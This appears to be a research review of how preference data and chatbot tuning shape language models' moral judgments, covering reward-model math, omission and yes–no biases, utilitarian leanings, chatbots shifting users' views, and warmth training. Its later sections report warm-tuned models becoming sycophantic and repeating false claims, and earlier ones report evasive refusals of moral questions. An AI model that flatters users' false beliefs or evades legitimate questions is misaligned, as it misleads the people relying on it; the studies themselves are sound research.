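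To compare the datasets directly, the researchers also had a language model check the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. An informal, expressive tone helped answers in Chatbot Arena and on Reddit, but in PRISM it hurt them more than any other feature did. Flippant jokes helped in Chatbot Arena and on Reddit and hurt in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasized harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. There seems to be no preference for or against formality that developers can expect in every dataset.

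| Dataset | Moral stance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refused the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Used disclaimers and other noncommittal language | −21 |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoided sexual content | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Explained its ethical reasoning instead of replying minimally | −2 |
| HH-RLHF | Gave no harmful or unethical advice | +14 |
| HH-RLHF | Went along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
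| PRISM | Answered a question about abortion with real information | +11 |
| PRISM | Discussed religion neutrally | +9 |
| PRISM | Avoided moral or political judgments and controversy | +8 |
| PRISM | Failed to present both sides' arguments | 0 |
| PRISM | Asserted definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declined to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Made practical suggestions instead of an ethical or social critique | +36 |
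| Community Alignment | Favored traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Stayed optimistic and left out social criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Left out social justice, the environment and AI | +5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfilled a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfilled a request that broke content guidelines | +10 |

PRISM raters disliked both strong opinions and refusals to take any position. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters want a model to engage with difficult subjects in a balanced way. Community Alignment raters strongly preferred practical suggestions, possibly because being lectured irritated them. We can't infer from either result how raters respond when a model recommends sacrificing someone.

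No named feature in any dataset separates utilitarian from deontological answers. Raters may still care about the distinction, because a dataset can only reveal a preference about something that differs between the paired answers. If both answers to every dilemma are sympathetic and refuse to endorse killing, raters have no chance to penalize a cold answer or a utilitarian one. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's pairs, which come from many models, differ in tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's pairs come from one model instructed to express diverse values, and differ more in subject matter than in style.

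### How a small preference can become a large change

A style penalty too small for a rater to notice could still matter after training. Developers commonly convert choices into rewards using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A's reward is one point higher, A should win about 73 percent of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these chances. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until the gaps between its rewards fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

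Consider a hypothetical set of answer pairs with the same verdict and reasons, in which one answer is detached and the other sympathetic. Suppose the detached answer wins 45 percent of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the difference between their rewards:

r_detached − r_sympathetic = ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20

The developer then tunes the chatbot to earn high rewards. Reward alone would push it toward whatever scores highest, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually based on KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. A weight, usually written β, sets the strength of the penalty.

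Suppose the original model uses each style half the time, and let p be the share of detached answers after tuning. The calculation has three steps:

1. The developer wants the p that maximizes average reward minus the penalty: p × r_detached + (1 − p) × r_sympathetic − β × [p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)].
2. At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = (r_detached − r_sympathetic)/β.
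3. With β = 0.1, the right-hand side is −0.20/0.1, or about −2. The odds of a detached answer are therefore exp(−2), or roughly 0.13 to 1, which makes p about 12 percent.

A style that loses 55 percent of comparisons would fall from half of all answers to about an eighth. The size of the drop depends heavily on the penalty weight, as the table shows.

| Detached answer's win rate | Share after tuning, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
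|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |

The result also depends on how often the original model gave detached answers. If 90 percent of its answers were detached, about 55 percent would still be detached after tuning with β = 0.1 and the same reward gap.

This is an idealized calculation that makes several assumptions:

- The reward model learns the gap exactly and applies it equally to every question.
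- Detached and sympathetic answers earn the same range of rewards apart from that gap.
- Tuning reaches the mathematical optimum, whereas developers may stop earlier.
- The developer doesn't rescale the rewards, which would change what a weight of 0.1 means.
- No other part of training, such as written principles or example answers, affects the style.

If raters preferred sympathetic replies about a bereavement but detached ones about a tax return, a good reward model would learn both preferences. The chatbot might then become warmer when discussing bereavement and cooler when discussing taxes.

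A 45 percent win rate for detached answers could also reflect a strong dislike among a few raters rather than a mild dislike among most. If one rater in ten always rejected detached answers and the other nine chose at random, those answers would win 45 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry calculation treats this the same as a slight preference shared by everyone. A small group that strongly distrusts cold reasoning could therefore have a large effect on the style that other users see.

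Movva and colleagues tested whether reward models learn such preferences, using Chatbot Arena visitors' dislike of refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had usually refused a harmful or sexual request that the other fulfilled, and visitors overwhelmingly preferred the one that complied. A reward model trained on the data picked the right answer in only 8.9 percent of safety tests, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. After they reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, accuracy rose to 46.2 percent with no detectable loss elsewhere.

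That is good evidence that a reward model can learn a preference from the data, and that a developer who notices the preference can correct it. But refusals had a 31-point disadvantage, far larger than the effects of most tone features. The experiment measured how the reward model scored answers and didn't test a chatbot tuned with it.

### Other reasons why detached answers might lose

The 45 percent in this example came from pairs with matching content. In ordinary preference data, the same number could appear even if nobody cared about tone. Suppose a fifth of detached answers are refusals, which win 25 percent of their comparisons, and the rest win 50 percent. Detached answers would then win 45 percent overall (0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 50), entirely because raters dislike refusals.

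Ratings of refusals and evasions are especially easy to misinterpret because these responses often sound impersonal. "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" is emotionally flat, but it also fails to answer the question. In moral conversations, a researcher could easily mistake raters' annoyance at evasive answers for distrust of unemotional ones.

Expressing sympathy takes extra words, so a sympathetic answer may also win partly because it seems more thorough. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a study of reward models, found that preferred answers were slightly longer and slightly more likely to sound joyful or loving, while rejected ones were slightly more likely to sound angry. Length, sentiment and politeness each had little influence on their own.

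Movva and colleagues controlled for word count, but this doesn't fully separate how raters respond to sympathy from how much they value advice. If two answers are the same length and one spends 40 words on sympathy, the other has 40 more words for advice, and a rater who prefers it may simply want the advice. When researchers add visible concern to an answer, they can keep either its length or the rest of its content the same, but it is hard to do both.

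Formatting can also hide a dislike of detachment. Headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists lowered that chance by 48 points, though an estimated 18 percent of raters preferred paragraphs. If analytic answers use more lists, they could win despite a tone that raters dislike, and a researcher who ignored formatting might conclude that raters like cold analysis.

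Preferences about topics can be misleading too. Community Alignment answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had often been irrelevant to the question. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got advice to rent or buy secondhand. The result doesn't necessarily mean that the raters didn't care about the environment, and 75 percent of them identified as politically center or left-leaning.

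Raters could reject answers in calculating language for the same reason. Someone who asks how to comfort a friend probably doesn't want a comparison of expected outcomes, but might want one when choosing between two charities. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that models gave more compassionate answers to compassionate messages and less compassionate ones to messages containing nuanced reasoning. A dataset may therefore contain few detached answers to distressed people or sympathetic answers to analytical ones.

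In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to suggest why raters had made 18,319 choices in Chatbot Arena. The suggested reasons included clarity in 48 percent of cases, thoroughness in 39 percent and accuracy in 29 percent, and a choice often had more than one. Humor and engagement rarely came up for computer science questions but mattered more in the arts and humanities. Many of the questions were technical, so even a strong reaction to cold moral reasoning might barely affect the totals.

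These reasons were also GPT-4o's guesses. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed some of the same choices to 50 people, who selected GPT-4o's suggestion more than 70 percent of the time, but those people hadn't made the original choices either.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, explain why the Bradley–Terry model can't identify the reason for a choice on its own. Unless developers add other assumptions, it treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason. For example, if a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we assume she wanted small classes and a focus on the liberal arts, but without those added assumptions the model can't rule out that she prefers names that come earlier in the alphabet.

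Even if raters preferred sympathetic answers to detached ones after controls for length, formatting, refusal and topic, this wouldn't show that they distrust the moral values behind the detached ones. They might find the sympathetic answers more pleasant, or believe that the model had understood the question more fully.

Training on raters' choices could bias a chatbot against detached reasoning even if no rater held that bias. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that predicts those choices without causing them. For example, if detached answers lose only because they are often evasive, a reward model might still learn to give low scores to detached answers that address the question directly.

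Asking raters about their reasons could reduce this risk. Wojtowicz and colleagues did so in experiments on moral dilemmas and movies, with about 450 people in each. After making a choice, participants saw plain-language statements of what the model would infer about their preferences, and could remove or change any that were wrong. These corrections helped the model predict choices it hadn't been given. A rater who rejected a cold answer because it was vague could use such a system to say so, although people don't always know why they preferred one answer to another.

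## How chatbot tuning changes a model's moral answers

If raters' reactions to moral answers shape chatbots, tuning should change how a model answers moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared versions of one model with and without chatbot tuning. The tuned version leaned toward doing nothing and toward answering "no", and the untuned version didn't. This is fairly good evidence that tuning can introduce biases into moral advice, but much weaker evidence that raters' preferences were responsible. Neither bias looks much like distrust of detached reasoning.

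### Doing nothing and saying "no"

In the first of their four studies, Cheung and colleagues compared how 285 people from a representative US sample and four tuned models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) responded to 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set a better overall outcome against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought.

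In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people only when altruism meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in an unpleasant job that helps others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25 percent of the time in those cases, but only about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

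In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, whereas a consistent deontologist would act when duty required it. Omission bias is easy to mistake for a deontological leaning because, in most sacrificial dilemmas, following the rule against killing means doing nothing.

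The second study, with 474 people, found the other bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice changed when the researchers reworded a question. In 404 Media's example, someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as an exception.

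The third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Rewording a question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. It changed the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The two biases are easy to confuse because answering "no" often means doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a friend who could put down a badly injured deer. In the table below, the first and third questions follow this example, and the other two reverse the wording.

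| What the friend will do by default | Question | Answer if you want the deer put down | Answer if you prefer inaction | Answer if you just say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for your instruction | Will you tell him to do it? | Yes | No | No |
| Wait for your instruction | Will you hold back from telling him? | No | Yes | No |
| Put the deer down | Will you stop him? | No | No | No |
| Put the deer down | Will you let him go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

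The first question alone would reveal very little, because a "no" could reflect a judgment that killing the deer is wrong, a tendency to avoid acting, or a tendency to answer "no" to most questions.

### The same model before and after tuning

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues tried to find out where the biases came from by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot version, and Centaur, which researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments.

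According to Dolan, the chatbot version of Llama showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. All three shared the same initial training, so that training can't explain the difference on its own. Further training doesn't always produce these biases either, since Centaur was trained further on records of how people behave and didn't show them. Something about turning Llama into an assistant seems to have contributed to the biases.

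Cheung and colleagues compared the model from before all of Meta's chatbot tuning with the model from after it, so their design can't identify which part of the tuning caused the change. Meta tuned the model with example answers and preference data, and also trained it to avoid harmful content. Raters may have preferred cautious advice, the example answers could have contained many refusals, or the model could have learned from Meta's safety rules that recommending an action is riskier than recommending none. Any of these could produce the same result.

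Llama 3.1 is a single family of models, and another company's tuning might have had different effects. Base models are also poor at following instructions, so they might show no consistent bias simply because they answer almost at random. Centaur makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because its developers had trained it to predict people's choices.

Cheung and colleagues write only that the biases "likely arise" from chatbot tuning and that they have "some evidence" for this. Maier goes further in an interview with Dolan, saying that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behavior "induced the biases".

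He also argues that people's ratings aren't enough to detect such problems. One rater may find it sensible when a chatbot advises someone to stay on an important call, and another may be equally happy with advice to help the roommate. Each sees only one answer, so neither can tell that the chatbot reversed its advice because of the wording.

That account doesn't require anyone to dislike calculation. Raters seem unlikely to value the word "no" for its own sake, especially since people show little of this bias themselves. The preference for inaction could come from raters who think it is worse for a chatbot to recommend a harmful act than to recommend letting harm happen. But those raters would be reacting to what the chatbot recommends, so they would also object to a warmly worded recommendation to act.

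*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compares base and tuned models on another moral bias, the Knobe effect. This is people's tendency to see a side effect as more intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even if the person responsible cared equally little about both. The researchers gave base and tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma 80 short scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies. Each model rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10, and the researchers repeated the set 283 times.

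The base models rated harmful and helpful side effects as similarly intentional, while all three tuned models rated the harmful ones as more intentional. Raimondi and colleagues then ran the base model up to a chosen layer and passed its internal activity to the tuned model at that layer. Doing this at one critical layer removed the bias. But the swap replaces everything the tuned model had computed up to that layer, so it is better evidence that tuning introduced the bias than of where the bias is located in the network.

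People show the Knobe effect, so tuning made these models more like people in this respect, but the yes–no bias made Llama less like them. Tuning evidently doesn't just pass on human moral intuitions, even if it sometimes does.

### Example answers and preference data, one after the other

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of preference data in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They used four models whose developers had published both a version tuned only on example answers and a later version also tuned on preference data. The later tuning used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chatbot from preference data without a separate reward model.

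Each model considered 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The researchers scored two things:

- **Reasons.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the reasons in each answer using a list of 16. Eight concerned outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and eight concerned duties or fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable. The score runs from −1 (all duties) to 1 (all outcomes).
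- **Choices.** When the groups differed in size, a score from 0 to 1 recorded how far the model favored saving the larger one.

| Model | Reasons after example answers | Reasons after preference data | Choices after example answers | Choices after preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.62 | Higher |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
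| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Preference data shifted the reasons toward duties in the three larger models, but shifted the choices toward saving more people in all four. A researcher would therefore conclude that preference data made the models more utilitarian if they scored only the choices, but usually less utilitarian if they scored only the reasons.

If the preference data had penalized utilitarian verdicts across the board, the models should have become less willing to save the larger group. But steering a car toward fewer people resembles the switch dilemma, where most people favor the utilitarian option, so we wouldn't expect raters to penalize it. The shift in reasons fits a little better with the idea that people prefer speakers who mention duties. But the changes were small and only four models were tested. AI models also supplied many of the ratings used to tune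 Tülu 3, so the preferences that changed its answers were not only those of human raters.

The moral theory that reward-based training favors depends on what the developer rewards. In *MoralReason* (2025), researchers rewarded one copy of a model for utilitarian answers and another for deontological ones. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement with the intended theory, both copies started at about 0.21. The utilitarian copy rose to 0.96 and the deontological copy to 0.66. In ordinary chatbot tuning, nobody chooses what to reward by deciding between deontology and utilitarianism.

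### Do newer models have the same biases?

Lee and colleagues criticized Cheung and colleagues for relying on only 13 moral dilemmas, and tested eight tuned models on 218. Each dilemma has two versions, like the first and third questions about the deer, and the researchers count omission bias when a model answers "no" to both. The rate of omission bias ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Within each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49 percent with 8 billion parameters and 11 percent with 70 billion.

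However, "no" always means inaction in this test. As the deer table shows, a model that answers "no" to everything would get the highest possible score for omission bias without preferring inaction. The researchers also selected dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it responded as five kinds of ethicist, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. These dilemmas produced an average rate of about 30 percent, compared with 17 percent for a random selection. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models but probably too high as estimates for ordinary moral questions.

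Tests of older models had already found a lean toward "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for the tendency to agree that is common in human surveys, and found that models leaned toward "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" in English questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

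*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the sources of this bias in ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas, some of them from Cheung and colleagues. A model's "yes" can reflect its moral verdict, a bias toward the word itself, or a bias toward the position where that option is listed. Huang varied whether the question asked if the model approved or opposed, and whether "yes" or "no" came first. He then repeated the test with neutral labels such as A and B. Scores range from −1 to 1, and negative scores indicate a bias toward "no".

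Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without extended reasoning, had a yes–no score of −0.91. About −0.70 of this came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the options. With neutral labels, it had no detectable tendency to reject what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna's ordinary yes–no score was close to zero (−0.08), but with neutral labels it leaned strongly toward affirming whatever the question proposed (+0.42), which a standard test for yes–no bias would have missed.

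Extended reasoning reduced bias in some models but not all. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting still had at least one detectable bias.

Huang also let most of the models state their decisions in their own words, and had two other models record which option each response favored. The models clearly chose one option in about 97.5 percent of the 23,035 responses, and these choices agreed well with their numerical ratings of the same options (a typical correlation of 0.87). The models therefore seem to have fairly stable moral leanings that a forced "yes" or "no" can hide. This is reassuring for people who describe a situation and ask what to do, but it may be less so for people who ask "Should I quit?", because that question already proposes an answer.

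Neither Huang nor Lee and colleagues tested untuned versions, so the newer results show that such biases persist, but not that tuning caused them. These results also make Cheung and colleagues' result harder to generalize. If tuning biases one model toward "no" and another toward "yes", a single preference among raters is unlikely to explain both.

### Are tuned models utilitarian?

Myers and Everett found that people expect machines to make moral decisions by counting lives. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compares GPT-4o with o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, to test whether better reasoning makes models decide this way. The researchers put two questions to each model 1,000 times. One began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and the other asked about pushing a person off the footbridge. Both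 required the model to answer "yes" or "no" and state how many people would die.

GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 41.5 percent of the time, and o1-mini did so 99.2 percent of the time. GPT-4o never answered "yes" to pushing the person, while o1-mini did so 40.1 percent of the time and refused to answer another 33.1 percent. Pfeffer and colleagues call this a utilitarian turn, but acknowledge that they tested only two dilemmas and one wording of each.

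In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with other wordings on GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. One version replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with a question about whether pulling it was morally permissible. Another described the whole scenario instead of naming it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, out of 100 answers for each wording.

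| Model | Lever: "Should I?" | Lever: "Is it permissible?" | Footbridge: "Should I?" | Footbridge: full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 | 86 | 97 | 5 | 43 |

GPT-4o scored low on the original lever question mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer. It said "no" only 17 percent of the time. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training, which can make a model avoid answering when asked for advice about killing someone. When asked for a moral judgment instead, GPT-4o almost always approved of the sacrifice. A researcher who counted its refusals as deontological answers would have badly misinterpreted the results.

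The footbridge result held up better, since the two reasoning models favored pushing more often when given a full description. GPT-4o-mini's answers are a reason not to read much into any one figure. It answered "yes" to pushing 92 percent of the time when asked whether this was permissible, and it answered "yes" to the lever question even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant. The same version of GPT-4o, given the same lever question, answered "yes" 30 percent of the time on March 5 and 14 percent on March 14.

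Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' verdicts were also highly sensitive to smaller changes, such as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Another complication is that models in Samway and colleagues' main experiment gave more utilitarian reasons but made less utilitarian choices when they chose before explaining. The experiment used the same car dilemmas with a larger set of models. When models reasoned first, their reasons were almost evenly divided between outcomes and duties (0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1), and they scored 0.79 for saving the larger group. When they chose first, their reasons favored outcomes more (0.23), but their score for saving the larger group was only 0.64.

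Part of the reason is how the researchers classified explanations. They counted "save the strong" as a reason about outcomes, though it can favor one athlete over five other people. They counted valuing every life equally as a duty, but models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group. Explanations can also contradict verdicts, as about 14 percent did in *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) when researchers told models to follow deontological rules.

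Raters usually score the whole response, so they can reward the explanation and the verdict together. A rater who likes an appeal to human dignity may approve of a recommendation to sacrifice one person to save five. This would push a model toward deontological language without making its choices less utilitarian, which is roughly what happened to the three larger models after training on preference data.

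How utilitarian a model appears also depends on the mix of dilemmas. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that 1,675 Iranian speakers of Persian and English had answered in earlier studies. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some and deontological answers to others. The scenarios ranged from taking your own son off a ventilator to save five patients to lying on a resume to get a job. Rejecting the lie is hardly evidence that a model isn't utilitarian, since the lie mainly benefits the liar. Some scenarios asked for "yes" or "no" and others for ratings of three options, so a simple count of utilitarian answers would mean little.

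In *CORDA* (2026), nearly all the models tested put avoiding direct harm ahead of reducing total harm unless the researchers told them to do otherwise. Himmelreich found that models almost always approve of pulling the lever, but pulling a lever is a much less direct way to harm someone than pushing him, and GPT-4o refused to endorse the push under every wording. Models also differ from each other. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which used dilemmas involving personal harm, the reasoning model QwQ endorsed utilitarian actions the most and GPT-4.1 the least.

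These tests suggest that tuned models often approve of sacrifices that most people accept and are more reluctant to approve of those that most people reject. This pattern could come from raters who reward agreement, a base model that learned common moral opinions from human writing, or a developer's rule against encouraging violence. Most of these researchers tested only finished chatbots, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

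### When the model changes the user

The influence may also run in the other direction. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, one that argued from deontological principles and one that argued from utilitarian ones. They measured participants' concern for outcomes and aversion to harm with process dissociation, the method that separated Clara from Tom. The first experiment had 124 participants and three stages:

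1. Participants judged 20 dilemmas on their own.
2. A week later, they discussed each of the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and then gave their own verdict.
3. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas again without a chatbot.

The two groups began with similar inclinations. The table shows how far apart they were afterward, in standard deviations (d).

| Inclination | Higher in the group that talked with | Right after the discussions | Two weeks later |
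|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | The deontological chatbot | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian | The utilitarian chatbot | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large differences for a single session. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and had no detectable effect on the other inclination. The deontological shift faded somewhat over the two weeks. The utilitarian shift also looked smaller, but that decline wasn't statistically significant.

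Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting effects as a sign that participants had internalized the arguments, but they may only have remembered them. The final test used the dilemmas they had already discussed, so someone who recalled a good argument about the crying baby could repeat the verdict without having changed her general outlook. New dilemmas would have been a better test. Also, 34 of the 160 people recruited dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been more interested in the discussions.

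The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that never spoke to a chatbot. Compared with that group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian inclination by 0.75. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations and had no clear effect on deontological inclination.

Participants then rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, including mandatory vaccination, firearm restrictions and legal euthanasia. The chatbots had not discussed any policies. The increase in deontological inclination was linked to less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and less agreement with 10 of them. The increase in utilitarian inclination had no clear link to views on any policy.

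Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who are anxious not to do wrong will prefer to leave existing policies in place. That resembles the preference for inaction in Cheung and colleagues' models, so a cautious chatbot might make its users more resistant to change. But Lyu and colleagues assumed in their analysis that the shift in moral inclination came before the views on policy and caused them, which the experiment couldn't confirm. They also designed their chatbots to argue for one side, whereas an ordinary chatbot might present several.

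Lyu and colleagues considered whether people would resist moral arguments from a machine because they see machines as emotionally detached. Participants still moved toward the chatbot's position, including when it was utilitarian. If they found the utilitarian chatbot cold, this didn't stop it from persuading them. The researchers did not vary the chatbot's tone, so a warmer version might have been more or less persuasive.

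Some of the people whom chatbots influence may later rate chatbot answers. This could create a loop:

1. A developer tunes a chatbot that tends to favor one kind of moral answer.
2. People who talk with it come to share some of that tendency.
3. Some of them later work as raters, or click a button to say which of two answers they prefer, and choose answers that fit their new views.
4. The developer tunes the next chatbot on those choices, which strengthens the original tendency.

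Pfeffer and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a chatbot could adopt its users' moral leanings and reinforce them through its advice. Lyu and colleagues' experiments support only the second step, and only for long discussions with a one-sided chatbot. The third step is plausible, since Bostyn and colleagues found that people trust partners who share their moral views. But Lyu and colleagues did not test the loop, because they did not ask participants to compare AI answers or train a model on participants' preferences.

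This feedback loop might be weak, because raters often follow detailed instructions, many use several chatbots with different leanings, and developers can change a model's answers without consulting raters. If the loop does operate, it could start from a bias that no rater originally held. For example, a safety rule might make a chatbot favor inaction, its users might gradually come to agree, and their ratings would then look like independent evidence that people want cautious advice.

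## Training models to be warmer or colder

If raters push chatbots toward a more sympathetic manner, the chatbots may also become less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models to sound warmer. The models then made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). The researchers use "sycophancy" to mean affirming what a user believes, whether or not it is true.

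### Five models and 3,667 friendlier replies

The researchers used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. They took 1,617 real conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. These contained 3,667 replies, including factual answers, creative writing, computer code, advice and refusals.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each reply as if the user's closest and most supportive friend were speaking. Its instructions were to keep every fact, validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and say "we".
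3. The researchers trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself.
4. They put the same questions to the original and warm versions of each model. There were 500 questions each on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers.

The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. After allowing for differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. In the disinformation test, one user asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina. The warm Mistral-Small suggested exploring this "intriguing piece of history together", then said many people believe he escaped and that declassified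 documents support the idea.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested what happened when users revealed something about themselves. They added a remark to each question, such as "Nothing seems to be going right", or had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
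| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last figure is a simple average, and the comparable average for unmodified questions is 6.8. False beliefs misled the original models too, but they misled the warm versions more.

### Why the abstract gives a larger range

The abstracts of both versions report that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, which is hard to reconcile with an average increase of 7.43 points. The preprint's results for each model show where the larger numbers come from.

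| Model | Extra errors, unmodified questions | Extra errors, sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.9 |

Only Mistral-Small's errors rose by more than 10 points on unmodified questions. The 27.5-point increase for Qwen-32B is the largest in the preprint's breakdown. Across all combinations of model and added remark, a little over a third of the increases were 10 points or more, most of them for Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The largest increase listed for GPT-4o was 8.1 points. These figures are averages across the four tests, so the increase on a single test could have been larger.

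The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which a reader could easily mistake for a typical result.

### Warmth or retraining?

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers needed to check that warmth was responsible. They had GPT-4o strip the empathy and encouragement out of the warm replies, leaving text that was concise, direct and emotionally neutral. They then trained Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on these cold replies. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

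On average across the tests, the cold Llama-70B's error rate was 4 to 8 points lower, while Qwen-32B's changed by about a point in either direction. For the *Nature* version, the researchers also trained a cold GPT-4o, which performed about as well as the original. Evidently, training a model to use a detached style doesn't have to make it less accurate. The cold replies were rewrites of the warm ones, so factual mistakes in the warm replies would probably have carried over. Bad facts in the training data are therefore an unlikely explanation for the warm models' errors.

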